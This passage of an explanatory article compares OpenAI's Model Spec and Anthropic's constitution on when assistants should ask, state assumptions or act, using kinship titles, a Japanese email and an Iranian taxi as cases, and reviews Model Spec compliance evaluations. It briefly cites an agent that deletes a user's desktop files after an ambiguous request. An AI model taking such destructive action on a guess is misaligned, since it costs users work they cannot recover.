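The assistant names the person in the note because the answer applies only to him. If it had stored "the user calls their uncle *chacha*", it would later use the wrong word for the user's mother's brother, and with more confidence than if it had stored nothing.

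A stored answer can also go out of date. A Korean uncle's title may change when he marries, and a Japanese supervisor's changes with a promotion. The assistant can mention the stored fact in one line to give the user a chance to catch such changes.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

Several AI developers publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) say in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write one.

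In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec contained a section titled "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this section among the guidelines, the weakest kind of rule. The assistant was generally to attempt the task and tell the user what information would improve the answer, but to ask first if the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request was too unclear.

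In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explained that users can override a guideline without saying so, through contextual cues, background knowledge or their history with the assistant. A user who always writes *tau-ji* in full Hindi script wouldn't need to ask for it. In the same version, OpenAI told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. OpenAI also called for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

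Agents get more freedom to assume. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that an agent should fill in missing details without asking, while carefully controlling the side effects of its actions. It should prefer reversible steps and avoid unpleasant surprises, and weigh this against finishing quickly. In the wedding example, an agent could draft all the invitations using its best guesses, but this guidance would count against sending them before the user has seen them.

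OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). From its title, the section seems relevant when it is clear which uncle the user means but the model is uncertain about the Korean word.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. An unstated convention is one example. The current version dates from 29 October 2026.

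Three of the changes are relevant to customs, and the first concerns ambiguous requests. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should cover all the likely meanings if it can. Otherwise, it should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might regret a request on reflection.

The second is a subsection titled "consider context carefully", which covers how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence of what people want. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that a model should adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. The limit on overgeneralising would rule out applying one uncle's title to another.

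Mowshowitz adds that models should, where possible, use this information "silently or naturally". That makes sense for a preference about the length of answers, but with a kinship term the assistant would be making a silent assumption, which users can't correct if they never learn that it relied on an old note. Briefly mentioning the note might count as using it "naturally", but this is unclear from the summary.

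The third change is a default about manners. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes "care" as one of the Spec's five values. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms and attending to the circumstances of the people affected, so the recipient's interests carry some weight.

OpenAI also made the rule about controlling side effects easier to override by moving it from root level, where no user could change it, to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though Claude Opus, which Mowshowitz consulted, judged that it made no practical difference.

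### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution therefore leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI's rules do.

In its guidance on helpfulness, Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to respect standards that users expect but don't mention, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The last instruction fits the case of the uncle well, provided the model recognises the ambiguity.

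Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time. Anthropic says Claude should look for a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. Claude should take special care before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. A clear and reversible choice is much like a stated assumption that the user sees before the message goes out.

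Developers who build on Claude can also set their own rules. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice on agents that stop before the work is done and on rules for approving an agent's steps. A company could, for instance, let the agent draft freely but require approval for every message to a client.

### The rules applied to three requests

The table is an interpretation of how these general rules would apply.

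| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi invitation to an uncle | List the greetings if practical, or ask | Ask, if the conversation doesn't identify the uncle | Whether a list is better than a question |
| Email to a supervisor in Japan | Follow Japanese business etiquette and anything known about the office | Follow the standards the user would expect | What to do if nobody has described the department's habits |
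| Reply to a taxi driver in Iran | Advise insisting on payment | Advise insisting on payment | How much to explain while the driver waits |

The two companies agree on the taxi, because the passenger's goal is clear and the model only has to know the custom. They differ somewhat on the invitation. OpenAI prefers to cover several meanings, which suggests giving the list of five greetings, while Anthropic's wording suggests asking a question, though it doesn't exclude a list. If an agent can send the invitation itself, both companies' rules favour showing it to the user first.

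The Japanese email is the hardest case. If the user's English draft begins "Dear Kenji", business etiquette calls for a surname instead, but the first name is a detail of the request, and OpenAI doesn't want context to override such details. The assistant would respect both by leaving a marked blank for the surname and explaining why. The added apology for "my failure to check properly" is easier to judge, because OpenAI warns against models that privately decide what a person "really" wants, and an employee may well not want to take the blame.

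Users can also override OpenAI's rule on social norms, since it is a default. For example, a Korean woman who no longer calls her husband's younger brother *doryeonnim* should be able to keep using his name.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples teach the model little about difficult cases, because several principles already lead to the same answer. The Japanese email is a difficult case because the supervisor's norms, the user's own words and the missing facts are reasons for different responses.

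### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI describes the Spec as a target for its models. When the October 2026 version came out, the company admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow an earlier version of the Model Spec. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested six models on 596 short conversations covering 225 rules. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median score over five attempts was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent and GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent.

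The model that did the grading got the top score. Grading its own replies may have helped it, although people checked the scoring instructions against replies they had labelled themselves. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up.

The test provides very little evidence about customs. It averaged fewer than three conversations per rule, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for clarifying questions or stated assumptions. It also covered only text conversations, so it didn't measure whether an agent would check before sending an invitation.

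GPT-5.4 rarely asks, but that doesn't prove it breaks OpenAI's rules, which also let a model cover several meanings or offer a safer version. If it had answered the uncle request with the five greetings, it would have followed the current Spec and still been counted as not asking.
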